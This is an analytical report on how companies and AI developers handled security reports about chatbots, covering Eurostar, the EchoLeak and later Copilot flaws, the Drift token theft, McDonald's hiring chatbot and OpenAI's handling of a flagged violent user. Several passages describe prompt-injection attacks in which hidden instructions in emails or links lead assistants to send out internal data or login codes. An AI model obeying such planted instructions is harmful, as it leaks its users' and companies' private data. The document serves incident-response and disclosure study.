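| The chat window runs web code | A real bug, but minor while it affects only the user's own session | Code that runs in another customer's or a support agent's session |
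| The server accepts arbitrary identifiers | Worth tightening, but no harm shown | Access to someone else's conversation |

His objection is fair on severity. Donald also acknowledged that the flaws weren't desperately serious, and he put more emphasis on what could happen if the chatbot later handled bookings or accounts. A security team that treated every revealed system prompt as an emergency would have less time for leaked addresses.

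A requirement to demonstrate harm is harder to apply to outside researchers. mldangelo notes that testing access to other users' conversations would have been outside the programme's rules. A researcher who follows the rules may therefore be unable to get the evidence that would make the report urgent. Eurostar's engineers could have safely obtained that evidence by creating two test accounts and trying to open one account's conversation from the other.

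Other researchers treat altered conversation histories as a vulnerability. Intelligibberish's *Your Customer Service Chatbot Is a Security Hole* (2026) describes a study of 17 chatbot plugins by Yigitcan Kaya and colleagues, which was accepted at a leading security conference. The plugins exposed more than 10,000 websites to prompt injection, and attackers could forge conversation histories and hijack the chatbots' tools. The Promptfoo developer partly agrees, since he also considers prompt injection serious when a chatbot has tools and weak access checks.

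### How the dispute affects triage

The label on a report can determine how quickly anyone looks at it. If a support agent files Donald's report as a vulnerability, the security team may investigate that day, but if she files it as a suggestion for improvement, the product team may put it on its list for next year. Either label might be defensible for a chatbot that only answers general questions.

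A minor flaw can become serious when the company adds a feature. Suppose the furniture retailer learns that users can alter earlier messages in its chatbot, rates the flaw as minor and closes the report. Six months later, product staff add order lookup, and the flaw might now help someone see another customer's address. The retailer could prevent this by noting on the closed report that staff must reopen it before the chatbot gets access to customer data.

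Companies seem to take a flaw more seriously once someone shows that it affects other people. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a bank's chatbot that could read customer data and trigger actions. Code hidden in a payment reference could compromise a customer's banking session when she asked the chatbot to list her transactions. The researchers say the bank quickly deployed a fix. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw rated P1, a top-priority label, after researchers showed that a malicious link could expose private conversations.

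These cases don't show that the bank acted faster because harm had been demonstrated. It may have a better security team than the train operator, and its flaw may have been easier to repair.

Even a serious flaw can go unreported if the finder can't reach anyone at the company. In a discussion of the Eurostar case on Hacker News (the technology forum, not the news site), one commenter describes a delivery company's chatbot that gave out names, addresses and photographs of people's homes to anyone who guessed a tracking number. The commenter had been unable to contact the company. Another recalls reviewing a chatbot before its launch and finding in under three minutes that it could look up any customer's past orders. Both stories are anonymous and can't be checked, but the second flaw closely resembles the furniture retailer's.

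A low severity rating doesn't justify ignoring the person who reported the flaw. One commenter who called the Eurostar findings mostly noise still thought the company should have acknowledged them. An acknowledgement commits the company to very little, and Donald would have known within days that his email had arrived.

### What Intigriti's researchers learned from companies' replies

Inti De Ceukelaire, the researcher who spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots, is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) adds some detail on how companies treated this kind of report.

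Most security teams would reportedly rate the misuse of a chatbot's transcript emails as "informative" and not in need of immediate attention. De Ceukelaire's phishing attack combined this misuse with a forged sender address. Someone who triages the two weaknesses as separate reports might close both as minor, so it helps if one person reviews all recent chatbot reports together, including the closed ones.

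Companies also decline some reports. De Ceukelaire's research included a way to make the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser send a one-time login code to an attacker in an email reply. Chrome's programme marked the report "Won't Fix". Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't give the reason, so the programme may have judged the risk to be small or misunderstood the attack.

The $50,000 he earned in bounties shows that some companies considered the findings worth paying for. The article gives no response times, so it's unclear how quickly they fixed the flaws, and it doesn't include the number of reports accepted or rejected. Intigriti also benefits when researchers believe that chatbot flaws pay well.

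### EchoLeak and the five months at Microsoft

The Copilot flaw, which its discoverers named EchoLeak, was much more serious than anything Donald demonstrated. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email, the instructions could make it send internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

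Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives such reports. In Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and found further security problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, once Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

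Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this. He attributed part of it to involving the right Microsoft teams and educating them about a new kind of vulnerability. In its statement, Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the flaw before it affected customers and said that customers didn't need to do anything, but it didn't explain the five months.

The record allows a rough division of that time:

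| Interval | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody has published when the flaw first appeared; Microsoft learned of it from Aim |
| Reaching the right team | Some part of January to April |
| Deciding | No date, but Microsoft had chosen to act by April |
| Repairing | Began by April and ended by 11 June |

Finding the right teams can therefore explain at most about three of the five months, unless Microsoft had to bring in more teams after the first fix. Microsoft must also have spent some of those three months reproducing the attack and writing the fix. It reserved the flaw's public identifier on 9 April, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). That fits Gruss's account, but companies can reserve identifiers in batches, so the date doesn't show when Microsoft accepted the report.

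Technical difficulty seems to explain most of the remaining two months. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes an attack that got past several protections in sequence, including a filter for hidden instructions and a feature that removes links. One step also relied on Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. Copilot's maintainers might not have been able to repair that part themselves, so the technical complexity may have caused some of the delay in finding the right people. In Microsoft's wider incident records, too, reassignment explained little of the longer repair times for generative AI.

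Companies that used Copilot had no public warning during those five months. Keeping the flaw secret made sense because early publication would have helped attackers. But without a warning, customers with especially sensitive files couldn't make an informed decision to stop Copilot from reading outside emails until the fix was ready. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Microsoft added any temporary protection before April.

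### Later Copilot flaws

The available dates do not show the faster fixes for later, similar flaws that would be expected if unfamiliarity had caused most of Microsoft's delay in fixing EchoLeak. The security company Varonis reported three of these later flaws, which it named Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | About 5 months |
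| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 | About 5 months |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not in Microsoft's record | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

The Reprompt dates come from Windows Central (2026) and the CoSnitch dates from Varonis' *CoSnitch*. Both flaws affected the free consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft may handle with different staff and priorities, so these two cases can't show that the company became slower. But they make it less likely that EchoLeak took five months only because it was novel.

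Microsoft released a partial fix for CoSnitch in February 2026, according to the German company Fame Systems. If that is right, the report reached people who could act on it within about two months, and roughly six of the eight months passed after the partial fix. EchoLeak also needed more work after its first fix. Getting the reports to the right people faster would have done little to shorten the time after the first fix in either case.

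Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" in its public record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but the flaw's score on the standard scale was 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the score reflects the fact that the victim had to click a link. That one click could have exposed emails containing login codes. A company that sorts reports by score alone might handle less damaging flaws first.

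A short repair time can also be misleading. Security researcher Michael Bargury's website, mbgsec (2025), describes a flaw in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. A researcher got a test copy of a customer-service assistant to email out customer records. Microsoft paid a bounty and blocked the wording he had used, but Bargury, like David C, doubted that blocking particular wording solves the problem. A company that measures only how quickly it closes reports may end up rewarding such narrow fixes.

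### What outside researchers can see

Researchers can usually document that a flaw existed and when they reported it. Their accounts are most reliable when the company confirms them, as Eurostar did by acknowledging the overlooked email. They are much less reliable about what happened inside the company. Donald couldn't see whether engineers had already started work, and Gruss knew about Microsoft's search for the right teams only from outside. Neither could know whether a different division of responsibility would have made the response faster.

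Researchers also choose which cases to publish. An accusation of blackmail attracts more readers than a polite reply and a quick fix, and Pen Test Partners, Aim and Varonis benefit from attention because they sell security services or products. Researchers do publish some quick responses, as with the bank's chatbot and McDonald's hiring chatbot, but readers still can't tell from the published cases how long companies typically take to respond.

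The times in these reports also differ from the time to mitigate in incident records. Researchers often count until the final repair, while a company may have blocked the known attack months earlier. A company can also reasonably spend longer testing a repair when no one is exploiting the flaw than it could during a leak.

Companies could make these cases far more informative by publishing four dates for each flaw: when the report arrived, when it reached the team that could fix it, when the first protection took effect and when the repair was complete. Microsoft's record of SearchLeak includes a severity rating, a score and a statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, but none of these dates.

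## Case reports: chatbots run by a supplier

Eurostar and Microsoft could repair their own chatbots once a report reached the right people. A company that rents its chatbot may have to wait for the supplier, which keeps most of the logs and controls the software. Two cases from the summer of 2025 illustrate this. In one, a thief used a sales chatbot's access to copy customer records from many companies. In the other, two researchers found they could read other people's conversations with McDonald's hiring chatbot.

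### How Drift opened other companies' records

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and often support tickets. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password and that also work for anyone who steals them.

Drift's maker, Salesloft, hired the incident response firm Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant's findings appear in the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*, where the combined company posts security notices. The attacker got into the account where Salesloft stored its code, then into Drift's cloud systems, and took the customers' tokens from there. The attacker didn't trick the chatbot's language model.

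The dates below come mainly from those notices and from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, according to Mandiant |
| 8–18 August | The attacker copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
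| 26 August | Salesloft announces the theft |
| 28 August | Google says other Drift connections are affected and disables Drift's link to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Salesloft acted 151 days after the intrusion began and two days after the known thefts from Salesforce had ended. Salesloft wrote that it had detected the problem itself. But Proofpoint, an affected customer, said Salesforce had spotted the suspicious activity first, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that collects such statements.

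Salesloft's first notice described "a security issue" but didn't mention theft. It said the company had disconnected Drift from Salesforce as a precaution and asked Drift administrators to log in and reconnect it. In many companies, that administrator probably works in sales or marketing and could have treated this as a routine task without telling the security team. Reconnecting was also risky, because Mandiant had not yet started its investigation. Mandiant's summary dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September but doesn't describe what the attacker did in the final two weeks.

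### Who received a warning

Salesforce warned HackerOne, BeyondTrust and Rubrik on 22 August, according to the tracking website. It warned JFrog the next day, according to JFrog's *Salesforce data incident identified, linked to Third-Party Salesloft Drift* (2025). Salesforce stored these companies' data and could see the suspicious access in its own systems.

On 26 August, Salesloft said it had notified all affected customers. But Pantheon's *Salesloft Drift Security Incident* (2025) reports that Pantheon learned of the theft on 28 August, and Elastic never received a notice. Elastic knew it used Drift, so it investigated after the public announcement and found that one email account had been exposed through a different Drift feature.

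Salesloft had also said that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. CyberScoop reports that Google's researchers then found evidence of wider damage, and that Drift could connect to 58 outside products. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates Salesloft's correction to 27 August. A company that used Drift without Salesforce could reasonably have closed its investigation on 26 August and had to reopen it the next day.

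Google told Cybersecurity Dive that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". This is the best available figure for the scale of the attack, but some of those organizations may not have lost data. CyberScoop counts the identity-security company Okta among them, although Okta blocked the attack.

### Cloudflare, day by day

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, used Drift to talk to visitors and Salesforce to handle support tickets. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the attack, with times in UTC.

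At 22:14 on 12 August, the attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential. Over the next two days, they studied what the account contained, including how support staff assigned and escalated tickets. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of the tickets in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the copying job, but Cloudflare's staff later reconstructed the theft from other logs.

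Cloudflare learned of this on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it, six days after the main theft. Salesloft had published its first notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare says it had no indication that the notice might concern its own systems.

Cloudflare says it "immediately launched a company-wide Security Incident Response" on 23 August, a Saturday. But according to its timeline, staff followed the suppliers' recommended containment steps that day, and the full investigation began on Monday. Cloudflare attributes the change to new information it had received by then, though the weekend may also have contributed.

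Staff from security, IT, product, legal and communications joined business leaders under a single incident command. Cloudflare doesn't list customer support among these teams, even though the attacker had stolen support tickets. It also doesn't name the person who decided to disconnect the supplier. On 25 August, staff disabled Drift's Salesforce account, revoked its credentials and removed all Salesloft software from Cloudflare's systems. They also disconnected every other outside product from Salesforce, then reconnected them one by one with new credentials.

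The stolen tickets were harder to deal with because customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into them when they need technical help, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for these. Staff wrote software to search the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let a program act on a customer's account. They replaced all 104 and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

Cloudflare notified affected customers by email and dashboard banners on 2 September, ten days after it learned of the breach. It could replace its own tokens without their help. But customers who had pasted in a password for another company's service would have to change it themselves, and Cloudflare did not warn them during those ten days.

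PagerDuty, which sells incident management software, posted a warning on 29 August, six days after Salesloft confirmed the compromise to it. The post said the incident had exposed no PagerDuty credentials. On 4 September, *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* (Parekh, 2025) reported that staff had since found PagerDuty API keys in some of the affected tickets. PagerDuty could have avoided this correction, and Cloudflare could have warned people sooner, if each had told customers that the tickets had been stolen and that it was still searching them for passwords and keys.

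Companies choose whether to publish accounts like these, and a company that is proud of its response is more likely to do so than one that left Drift connected for another month. The tracking website lists only 31 companies, less than 5% of Google's total. Thirteen of its summaries describe the company's actions as immediate or prompt, but only eight give the date when the company learned of the problem.

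### McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a website where job applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia. The supplier, Paradox.ai, runs it. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry took an interest after seeing complaints on Reddit about nonsensical answers. They first tried prompt injection, which failed, according to their account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

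They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and typed "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. When they opened their own test application, they saw that the website requested it by a number close to 64,185,742. When they changed it to a lower number, the site showed another applicant's contact details. The furniture retailer's lookup tool had the same basic flaw.

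Paradox.ai had no public contact for security reports, so the researchers resorted to "emailing random people". They said the company's security page told visitors only that they did not need to worry about security. The researchers reported the flaws to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at the same time.

| Eastern time | What happened | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June, 17:46 | The researchers report the flaws | 0 |
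| 30 June, 18:24 | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details | 38 minutes |
| 30 June, 19:31 | The "123456" login no longer works | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 1 July, 21:44 | The researchers ask for an update | 27 hours 58 minutes |
| 1 July, 22:18 | Paradox.ai confirms that it has fixed both flaws | 28 hours 32 minutes |

Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says the company fixed the problem "within a few hours". This is consistent with the researchers' log, because they may have learned of the repair only when they asked. The log shows that initial containment was fast, but only Paradox.ai knows exactly when it finished the repair. The log also omits any time the researchers spent looking for someone to email.

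### Records exposed and records viewed

The researchers say the flaws gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai says the records were chat interactions and most contained no personal information, but it doesn't say how many contained some. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. SecurityWeek changed the headline of its report because no information had leaked online.

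When the report arrived, nobody could yet have known who else had found the flaw, so the number of records that could be accessed was the better guide to urgency. The number viewed matters more for deciding which applicants to notify, but its accuracy depends on how thoroughly the company searched its logs.

Paradox.ai says its records show that nobody else had used the test account since 2019. That is only partly reassuring, because the researchers say anyone with a McHire account could have exploited the numbering flaw. The company would have had to check requests from every account to rule out earlier access, and it doesn't say in its statement whether it did.

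Paradox.ai also said the incident affected only one client. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had stolen a Paradox.ai developer's passwords in June 2025. The developer had once used the same seven-digit password for several large clients' accounts, including those of Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. These findings suggest that the weak password on the test account was part of a wider problem, but they don't show that anyone took those clients' data.

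### Where the time went

| Interval | Drift, as Cloudflare experienced it | McHire |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | More than ten days from the first login to the warning | About six years for the test account; unknown for the numbering flaw |
| Reaching the right team | Apparently the same day | Less than 1 hour 45 minutes after the report, plus any search for a contact |
| Deciding | Up to two days before the full response | Within the same 1 hour 45 minutes |
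| Repairing | Began on 25 August; Cloudflare replaced the exposed tokens by 29 August | "A few hours", according to Paradox.ai |

In both cases, the companies took far longer to notice the problem than to cut off access once warned, although Cloudflare then took ten days to notify its customers. The consequences of noticing late were very different, because Cloudflare's tickets were stolen before anyone there knew about the attack, whereas the first people known to have found the McHire flaw reported it. Paradox.ai's response was also easier, since it could disable one login and repair one piece of software without waiting for hundreds of customers to search their tickets.

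### Contracts and contacts

None of these public accounts quotes the contract between a deployer and its supplier, so they can't show whether a notification deadline or a named contact would have helped. CoSAI's Shared Responsibility Framework recommends that companies settle these points before launch.

The McHire case shows a limit of relying on a supplier's certificates. Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed two well-known security audits, but it told Krebs on Security that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Requiring both audits might therefore not have prevented the "123456" account at McDonald's.

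In *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, published in Communications of the ACM, Adam Pilton, an adviser at Heimdal, says failures with default passwords often happen because the supplier and its customer each assume the other will change them. This resembles diffusion of responsibility between companies. Tony Smales, a technology consultant, mainly blames Paradox.ai because the account was outside McDonald's login system. He also thinks McDonald's should have demanded proof that no default passwords remained. Neither cites internal evidence of what the two companies had agreed.

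A published security address seems to matter less than whether the person who opens the email recognises the problem and knows whom to call. Eurostar had a published reporting route and still overlooked an email for weeks, while Paradox.ai had none and disabled the login within two hours of the report. Paradox.ai has since promised to publish an address, which would have saved the researchers some effort. McDonald's may have helped too. It replied first and said it had ordered Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately, but it is unclear from the log whether this made the supplier act faster.

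### What disconnecting a supplier can achieve

Many of Drift's customers disconnected it themselves. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) says the company did so as soon as it learned of the breach. Workday also disconnected Drift and began checking which of its own suppliers used it. Disconnecting Drift protected these customers from further misuse of its access, but came too late to protect the data stolen between 8 and 18 August.

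Okta had a better defence in place before the attack. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits a setting that restricted which internet addresses could connect to its Salesforce account. The attacker had a stolen token but tried to connect from an address that wasn't allowed, so the attempts failed without anyone at Okta having to notice them first. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says its controls also protected it when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, in late 2025. Okta sells identity security and has good reason to publicise this, but the explanation is plausible.

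Salesforce could disconnect a supplier from all its customers at once. On 28 August, it cut off Salesloft's other products as well as Drift, according to Salesloft's notices and Pingoru's *Salesloft incident* (2025). Salesloft said there was no evidence that anyone had misused the other products. Its customers could no longer synchronise records between Salesloft and Salesforce, and some lost access to their sales forecasts. Salesforce's caution was reasonable while Mandiant was still investigating, but the disconnection disrupted companies that had no say in the decision.

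McDonald's probably couldn't have contained the McHire flaw by disconnecting the chatbot from its jobs website. The applicants' records and the login page for Paradox.ai's staff were on the supplier's systems, and both could have stayed online after McDonald's removed the chatbot. A furniture retailer that rents its chatbot would have a similar problem if the supplier stored copies of its orders. The retailer's shutdown plan should explain how to revoke the chatbot's access to order data and name someone at the supplier who can lock down the copies, even at the weekend.

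## Case reports: alarms raised inside AI developers

A warning from a company's own staff or software should be easier to act on than an email from a stranger, because nobody has to look for a contact or rule out blackmail. But the employee who notices a problem often can't fix it alone. At OpenAI in 2025, staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people, and the company's leaders decided against it. At xAI the same year, someone changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without the required review.

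### How OpenAI handled the flagged account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at her former school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Most of what is publicly known about that decision comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and from a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O’Leary, 2026).

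| Step | What happened | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, June 2025 | Software flagged the account, which had described gun violence over several days | The software passed it to human reviewers |
| Review | Reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police | Reviewers could ban accounts, according to a later OpenAI post |
| Debate | About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged leaders to alert Canadian police | These employees could recommend a referral |
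| Decision | OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police | Leaders, though which ones is in dispute |
| Second account | She opened another account, which OpenAI's software for catching banned users missed | Nobody, because OpenAI says it didn't know |
| After the attack | OpenAI contacted the police and later found the second account | OpenAI |

The warning reached people who saw a possible threat, and some of them pressed for action, so diffusion of responsibility is a poor explanation for the outcome. The report also reached the people with authority, who considered it and said no.

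According to the Journal, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary writes that OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had predicted it might have concluded that it wasn't imminent. A test that requires an imminent threat suits a user who says he is driving to a school now much better than one who may become dangerous over several months, and a company that uses it needs some other way to deal with the second kind of user.

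### Who made the decision

The Journal attributes the decision to unnamed "OpenAI leaders". Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports for NPR that thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 accuse the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, of overruling the investigators. The lawsuits allege that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. The complaint that Bond quotes makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand.

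Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that public relations had played a part. In Bond's account, Kwon didn't say who made the decision.

A company may have good reasons not to name an employee in public after a mass killing. But the dispute leaves outsiders unable to tell whether one person had clear authority over referrals in June 2025 or several executives decided together. A dated internal record of who decided and why would make this clear and protect anyone wrongly accused.

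### What the ban achieved

The ban was OpenAI's only containment measure, and it failed when Van Rootselaar opened a second account. O'Leary says OpenAI discovered that account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. Unlike a referral, a ban also causes the company to lose track of users once they leave or change accounts, so any later warning sign may look like the first.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about updates made in autumn 2025, which was after the ban.

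These numbers support OpenAI's argument that the plaintiffs quoted the conversations selectively. They also raise a question about monitoring, because a reviewer might want to look at a user whom the model refuses hundreds of times. The published reports don't divide the refusals between the two accounts or show whether any on the second account led to a human review.

### Disagreement over how often to call the police

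In May 2026, the Journal published a second report that relies on unnamed sources, Wells' *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, about OpenAI's handling of violent users more generally. According to Inshorts' summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. At a meeting, some staff wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

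This is an ordinary disagreement between two teams with different jobs. Investigators read the threatening messages, while lawyers consider what could go wrong if the company gives private conversations to the police. If both teams report to Kwon, as he says, he can settle the disagreement. The sources don't show how often he had to, or what he decided.

OpenAI publishes little that would help outsiders judge the number of referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026 and 28 emergency government requests for data, but gives no figure for violent users whom OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative. The gap between 126,597 and 15 to 30 exists partly because US companies must by law report child sexual abuse material they find. Software can also recognise known abuse images, whereas someone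 has to judge whether a violent conversation is a plan, a story or a joke.

### The case for restraint

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Such a visit may also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop telling it about violent thoughts, which removes a chance to direct them to help.

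In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it might refer users to law enforcement. Futurism responded that this could enable hoaxes, in which someone impersonates another person and makes violent threats to ChatGPT to send the police to that person's home. Critics were attacking OpenAI for being too willing to report people two months after it had decided not to report Van Rootselaar.

The strongest reason for caution is that even very good reviewers could refer far more people who won't attack anyone than people who will. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it flags for violence or how many of those users later hurt anyone, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. If the reviewers refer nine of the ten attackers and only 5% of everyone else, they will also refer about 500 people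 who won't attack anyone.

- Correct referrals: 9
- False alarms: 5% of 9,990, or about 500
- Share of referrals that involve a real attacker: 9 ÷ 509, or about 2%

Even if the reviewers cut their false-alarm rate to 1%, police would still visit about 100 harmless users, and more than nine in ten referrals would be wrong. Police who receive hundreds of mistaken reports may take the next one less seriously.

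But a false alarm does much less harm if the police check their own records before visiting someone. In this case, the Journal reports that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI presumably didn't know about the guns, and the police didn't know about the flagged conversations. A referral would have let the police consider both. It still might not have prevented the attack, since the police already had reason to worry about her.

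### What critics say

Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting someone, or only for the risk of reporting too many people. The firm represents the victims and their families, so it is not neutral, but the question is a good one. Restraint in reporting protects many people from a fairly small harm, but the people it may fail to protect have no say in where the company sets the threshold.

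Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that companies should have to report violent threats because only people who profit from the product examine its safety systems. He left before the account was flagged, so he can't say what happened in this case. A reporting law would also need its own threshold, and a low one would produce the same false alarms.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

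Anyone who reads the flagged conversations now knows about the killings that followed, so remarks that seemed ambiguous in June 2025 will look like obvious warnings. It is also easy to forget the other users who wrote similar things and did not act on them. Whether she later hurt anyone doesn't prove whether the decision was reasonable.

A fairer test would be for OpenAI to mix her conversations from June 2025 with others that reviewers flagged that month, remove the names, and give them to experienced threat assessors who don't know which are hers. If most of them picked hers for referral, the threshold or the leaders' interpretation of it was probably wrong. If they chose 50 others first, the decision would look much more defensible. Her case is now so well known that it might be hard to find assessors who wouldn't recognise it.

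Outsiders can judge some parts of the process without any of this by asking whether OpenAI had named a decision-maker, whether that person heard the investigators' reasons directly, and whether anyone planned to look at the case again. OpenAI could also have taken a middle course, such as getting an outside expert's opinion before choosing between a ban and a call to the police.

### What OpenAI changed

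In her letter, sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account. She also promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct contact for Canadian police, which DW reports the company has since set up.

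O'Leary says OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that some of this work predated the attack. If the new criteria were already in use by then, someone could have applied them to the cases that had narrowly missed the old threshold. The letter doesn't say whether anyone did. A company that lowers a threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with any its staff disagreed about.

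OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process in more detail. Software flags a conversation, trained staff review it in context, and more serious cases are investigated further using structured criteria. The company also uses firmer wording on referrals, having said in August 2025 that it "may" refer an imminent threat to law enforcement and now saying "we notify law enforcement".

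These changes deal with the threshold much more than with who decides. Neither document names the role that makes the final decision, sets a time limit for it, or explains what happens when investigators and lawyers disagree. OpenAI, which also scored poorly on naming risk owners in its safety framework, could publish the decision-maker's job title without revealing anything about a particular case.

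The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. OpenAI argues in court that it had no legal duty to alert them. The apology is compatible with that argument, since a company can regret a decision that the law left to it.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

| Proceeding | What it concerns | Latest known position |
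|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by victims, families and witnesses | Negligence, and aiding and abetting the attacker | 37 claims in California; OpenAI wants them dismissed |
| British Columbia's lawsuit | Costs to the province, and changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence | Filed on 21 September 2026 |
| Police investigation | The attack | Still open in December 2026 |
| Coroner's inquest | Mental health care, guns, and how online platforms share information with police | Announced in March 2026 without a date |
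| Provincial privacy commissioner's investigation | Information from OpenAI related to the shooting | OpenAI is challenging an order to produce documents |

The count of 37 comes from Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI makes two main arguments against the lawsuits. One is that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn others when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The distinction has some merit, because a therapist has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only text. But that text was an exact record of what the user wrote, which a therapist may not have.

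OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) explains that the police officers, school officials and mental health providers are there, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas. Their testimony matters for deciding whether a referral would have changed anything, but the important witnesses on who at OpenAI rejected the referral are more likely to be in California.

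*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by 18 September. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed the motion containing its duty-to-warn argument weeks before 7 December, the date some reports give, and that only the unredacted text was new on that date.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the attacker's conversations entirely sealed, Bot Mutiny reports. She allowed redactions for weapons instructions and references to third parties, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December. The complete logs remain under negotiation. The excerpts in the complaints will let outsiders read some of what the attacker wrote, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose them to support their case.

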